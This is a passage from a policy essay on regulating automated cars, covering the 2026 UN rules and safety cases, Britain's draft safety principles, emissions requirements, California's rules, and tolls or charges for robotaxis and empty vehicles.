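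Traffic law can fill this gap. If a town closes the street to through traffic from 8 to 9 in the morning, an automated car has to stay out because the regulation requires it to obey the country's traffic rules. Human drivers sometimes ignore such signs when they are late, but a car that reads the sign correctly should obey it every time. This makes ordinary traffic orders a more effective way to serve social goals.

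Bad rules also do more harm when cars always follow them. A pointless 20 km/h limit that most drivers ignore would delay every automated car. As automated cars spread, towns will have more reason to review their old signs, much as the European expert group suggested.

### A worldwide regulation and its imaginary driver

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle standards adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. The first is a regulation under a 1958 agreement whose members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It is binding on the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it is a non-binding template, and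 each country decides whether to put it into law.

Reports disagreed about when the binding version would take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month after the vote. The official notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It will not bind countries that object or give notice that they do not intend to apply it yet.

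Both sets of rules depend on a safety case, which is the maker's structured argument, supported by evidence, that its car is safe. A maker might claim that its car passes cyclists safely, explain that the car waits whenever it cannot leave 1.5 metres of space, and submit results from simulations, a test track and public roads. The authorities review the argument and can ask for more tests. The maker must also run an audited safety management system, record data from its cars and, once the cars are on sale, report serious incidents.

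The requirements are broad. The draft of the global version says that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision" and that the car must try to reduce the severity of any crash it cannot avoid, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets no numerical standards. Session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) confirm that the drafters chose to rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

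This approach suits automated cars, which encounter too many situations for any fixed list of tests to cover. It also gives the maker considerable influence, because the maker chooses the claims and gathers most of the evidence. A regulator with few engineers may struggle to notice what a long safety case has left out.

The main benchmark is that an automated system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This driver is hypothetical, so someone has to define him. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance that would let makers use a model of a reference driver, a list of good driving behaviours, or a combination, without presuming that any one approach is better. Makers would have to explain their choice and take account of national differences.

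How a carmaker describes the careful driver it uses as a benchmark can make a large difference to how far its cars travel before stopping. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 7 metres in half a second. If one maker assumes a driver who reacts half a second more slowly than the driver another maker assumes, it can claim to match a careful driver with a car that needs about 7 metres more to stop. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the reaction time it expects.

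The benchmark also covers only safety. A careful driver might take the school street at 20 km/h and endanger hardly anyone, but still add to the noise and exhaust. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, instead wanted regulators to make sure that responsibility does not pass to the user while the automated system is driving.

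In May 2026, a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the draft's definition of other road users. Other experts noted that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car must handle, and some asked whether the change would require cars to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal further. The German commission had already addressed part of this question in its rule 7, which requires a car to accept harm to animals or property if that will prevent injury to a person.

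### America and China

The United States helped write the global version but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin a process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give written reasons if it finds it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not put the text into its own regulations. American vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a flexible safety case does not meet either requirement.

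China may follow the global draft more closely. At a United Nations meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records this statement but does not list the provisions. A more detailed rule would leave less to the maker's judgement, but whether it would protect pedestrians better depends on what the details require.

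### Britain's ten principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The transport secretary must "have particular regard" to them when deciding whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, and must report every year on how automated cars perform. The principles carry more force than advice but are less strict than a fixed limit, because a minister could weigh a car's weakness on one principle against its strength on others.

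The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set out ten draft principles in June. Principle 1 is that self-driving vehicles should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, including speed limits. The Code contains advice as well as law. Under the Code, drivers should leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres when overtaking at up to 30 miles an hour, and give way to pedestrians waiting to cross a side road that the driver is turning into. Many human drivers do neither, but a car that did both would regularly delay its passengers for other people's benefit, whatever they wanted.

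The draft does not explicitly allow a car to break a rule to avoid danger. Principle 3 calls for "contextually appropriate" action to avoid harm, so a minister could probably excuse a car that crossed a line to avoid hitting a child, but would find it harder to excuse one that did so to save its passengers ten seconds. Makers would benefit if the government stated more clearly which rule violations it will accept.

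Under Principle 7, automated cars should be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, children, older people and others at greater risk. Drivers at the Leicester workshops had wanted the word "considerate" in the safety standard itself. British law already makes it an offence for a human to drive without reasonable consideration for other people, so the principle extends an existing duty to automated cars.

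Principle 6 deals most directly with how risk is distributed. According to its heading, self-driving vehicles should improve road safety "for all", but under the text below it, they need only avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose automated cars reduced yearly injuries among car occupants from 600 to 300 but raised pedestrian injuries from 200 to 220. Total injuries would fall by 35%. Road safety would not have improved for pedestrians, but a minister could argue that a 10% rise in their injuries was not disproportionate when so many other people had benefited.

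The government's explanation is stricter than its draft, stating that the overall improvement should not make any group less safe. Deleting the word "disproportionate" would align the principle with that aim, but a chance rise in injuries from one year to the next among a small group, such as horse riders, could then breach the principle. A better version might forbid only increases in injuries that evidence shows the automated cars caused.

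The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, Lightwood (2026) told Parliament that the government intended to present the final statement for approval in 2027, so the wording of the ten principles can still change.

### Why the government did not aim higher

The Act allows a standard equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and the draft sets an "equivalent" one. The government argues that this is already well above average, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

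Several of its other reasons are practical. The United Nations regulation uses nearly the same benchmark, and a higher one would mean additional requirements for makers who wanted to sell in Britain. The government expects these requirements would delay the cars and any reduction in deaths they might bring. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence also thought that very cautious cars might provoke people behind them to drive aggressively.

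The government adds that nobody has defined a standard higher than "careful and competent". This argument is weaker, because the government also admits that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent". It proposes to fix that by listing behaviours such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It could have described a higher standard in the same way, for instance by requiring cars to detect hazards earlier than a good driver would. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a fairly demanding definition of a careful and competent driver for automated lane keeping, namely someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

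The government has mixed public support. In an earlier consultation on the standard, 56% of respondents favoured it and 39% opposed it. The research group DG Cities found that requiring automated cars to be safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase support for them. If so, a higher standard might slow the makers down but persuade more people to use the cars, which would reduce the harm from the delay.

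The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Its reason is sound for the first years, when there will be too little data to tell whether the cars meet such a target. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles. A fleet of 100 automated cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year and as dangerous as ordinary traffic, would take about 40 years to reach one expected death. Minor collisions are more common and would provide enough data sooner, but official records miss many of them. These objections will be much weaker once thousands of automated cars are in service.

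### Emissions get a car park

All of these rules are much less demanding about emissions. Britain's ten principles do not mention emissions, although the cars must still meet the environmental standards that apply to other vehicles. An automated car can meet those standards and still take a longer route, accelerate hard or drive around empty.

The European Union has one small exception in its 2026 amendment, which requires a self-parking car to "minimise environmental impact by planning an effective and efficient trajectory" to where it meets its user. The requirement applies in parking areas, at speeds of up to 30 km/h. Jayawardana and colleagues' simulations suggest that a city would gain far more from a similar rule for the approach to traffic lights.

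The United Nations has put off dealing with the energy that automated cars' systems use. Draft minutes of an October 2026 meeting, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, record that a task force on automated driving agreed to leave the issue to a separate working party. If a car's sensors and computers draw one kilowatt and it averages 25 km/h in town, they use 40 watt-hours per kilometre. An electric car might need 160 to move, so automation would add a quarter to its consumption and could cancel out all the energy saved by smoother driving.

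### California's electric driverless cars

A California law passed in 2021 requires new light-duty driverless cars to be zero-emission from 2030, starting with the 2031 model year. This serves a social goal with little effect on passengers, who still choose their destination and usually get there about as quickly. It also changes little for Waymo, whose robotaxis are already electric.

California's law on driverless cars applies only as far as federal law allows. In 2025 Congress revoked the federal permission for the state's broader plan to phase out new petrol cars. This did not repeal the driverless car law, but it gives a carmaker that challenges it a stronger argument. The SELF DRIVE Act, a federal bill introduced in February 2026, is meant to replace state-by-state rules for automated vehicles with a national framework. If it passes, its effect on California's law would depend on how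 broadly courts interpret it.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which gives robotaxi companies permission to carry passengers, adopted goals in 2020 that went beyond passenger safety. It wanted robotaxis to reach all communities, including disabled people, to improve transport in poorer areas, and to reduce greenhouse gases and air pollution. The commission set no numerical targets, but it required companies to report every quarter on matters such as where they served passengers, how many wheelchair-accessible rides they gave and how far their cars drove.

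Reporting can reveal that a company avoids poor districts and give the commission the evidence it would need for a stricter rule, but it does not oblige the company to serve those districts. Few other governments have asked robotaxi companies for information about anything beyond safety.

A separate California programme for ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft sets targets for carbon dioxide per passenger mile. If a petrol car drives three miles empty to collect someone for a six-mile trip, the company divides nine miles of emissions by six passenger miles, so empty driving worsens its score. An electric car scores zero however far it drives empty, so the measure has no effect on the congestion and tyre dust from those empty miles.

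### Limits and prices

A government can also leave the car's software alone and charge for the harm a trip causes. The passenger then decides whether the trip is worth the higher price.

Suppose three passengers would each save three minutes by using the school street, and each trip past the school does $1 of harm to other people. The first passenger values a minute at $0.10, the second at $0.30 and the third at $1, perhaps because she is late for a hospital appointment. The town could do nothing, close the street or charge a $1 toll. The totals below exclude the toll itself because the town can spend what the passenger pays.

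| Policy | Trips past the school | Value of time saved | Harm to others | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | $4.20 | $3.00 | $1.20 |
| Street closed | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1 toll | 1 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 |

The toll does best because it diverts the two passengers for whom the short cut is worth less than the harm it causes, and lets the third through. A closure treats all three alike. A weight in the car's objective function could achieve the same result as the toll, but only if it reflected how much each passenger valued a minute. Passengers asked for that value have a reason to exaggerate it when their answer costs them nothing.

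The result depends on the town's estimate of the harm. If each trip actually did $4 of harm, the $1 toll would leave a net loss of $1, and closing the street would have been better. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when officials are uncertain about costs, a fixed limit tends to work better if each additional unit does much more harm than the last, while a price tends to work better if harm rises steadily. Each additional kilogram of carbon dioxide does about the same damage as the one before, which is a good reason to tax carbon and let people decide where to cut back.

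Danger to particular people is harder to price. The third passenger may value her time highly because she has an urgent appointment or because she is rich. Berkey objects to wealthy people buying safety by putting others at greater risk, and the same objection would apply if they could buy the right to drive past a school. Giving the toll revenue to the school would help, but the children would still be in danger from the cars of those who paid. A town could reasonably close the street while children are arriving and charge a toll at other times.

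Tolls also leave the passenger less choice in a robotaxi than in a private car. If the company charges a fixed fare, it pays the toll itself and chooses the route that costs it least. The passenger can choose only if the app offers routes at different fares.

Charges can also reduce the number of trips, whereas a carbon weight or an electric motor gives nobody a reason to walk.

### Charging for empty cars

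An empty car still takes up road space. The transport researcher Adam Millard-Ball estimated in 2019 that an automated car could circle the streets for about 50 cents an hour, far less than parking costs in many city centres. If parking costs $3 an hour and the car circles at 15 km/h, a charge of about 17 cents a kilometre would make circling cost as much as parking. But the car could then reduce the charge to 50 cents an hour by slowing to 3 km/h, which would block the traffic behind it. Charging for each minute on the street instead would remove the incentive to slow down.

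No government seems to have introduced a charge specifically for empty automated cars. San Francisco taxes fares, including those for driverless rides, at up to 3.25%. The full rate would be about 66 cents on the average Waymo fare in Obi's comparison, but the tax doesn't apply when a car is driving empty because there is no fare. When New York City began charging for driving in lower Manhattan in January 2025, it set a fee of $1.50 for each app-hailed passenger trip, which also doesn't cover driving between passengers.

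In November 2025 the British government announced a tax of 3p a mile on electric cars from April 2028, mainly to replace lost fuel duty. The tax may also end up charging robotaxis for driving empty. An electric robotaxi that drove 20,000 empty miles a year would owe £600 for them, a small sum for a taxi business. The rate would be the same on a quiet country road as in a traffic jam.

A city may not have the power to set its own charges or limits. Since 2017, Texas has barred its local governments from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin cannot write its own driving rules for robotaxis. The city can still change the speed limit on a street or close the street to through traffic, if the restriction also applies to human drivers.
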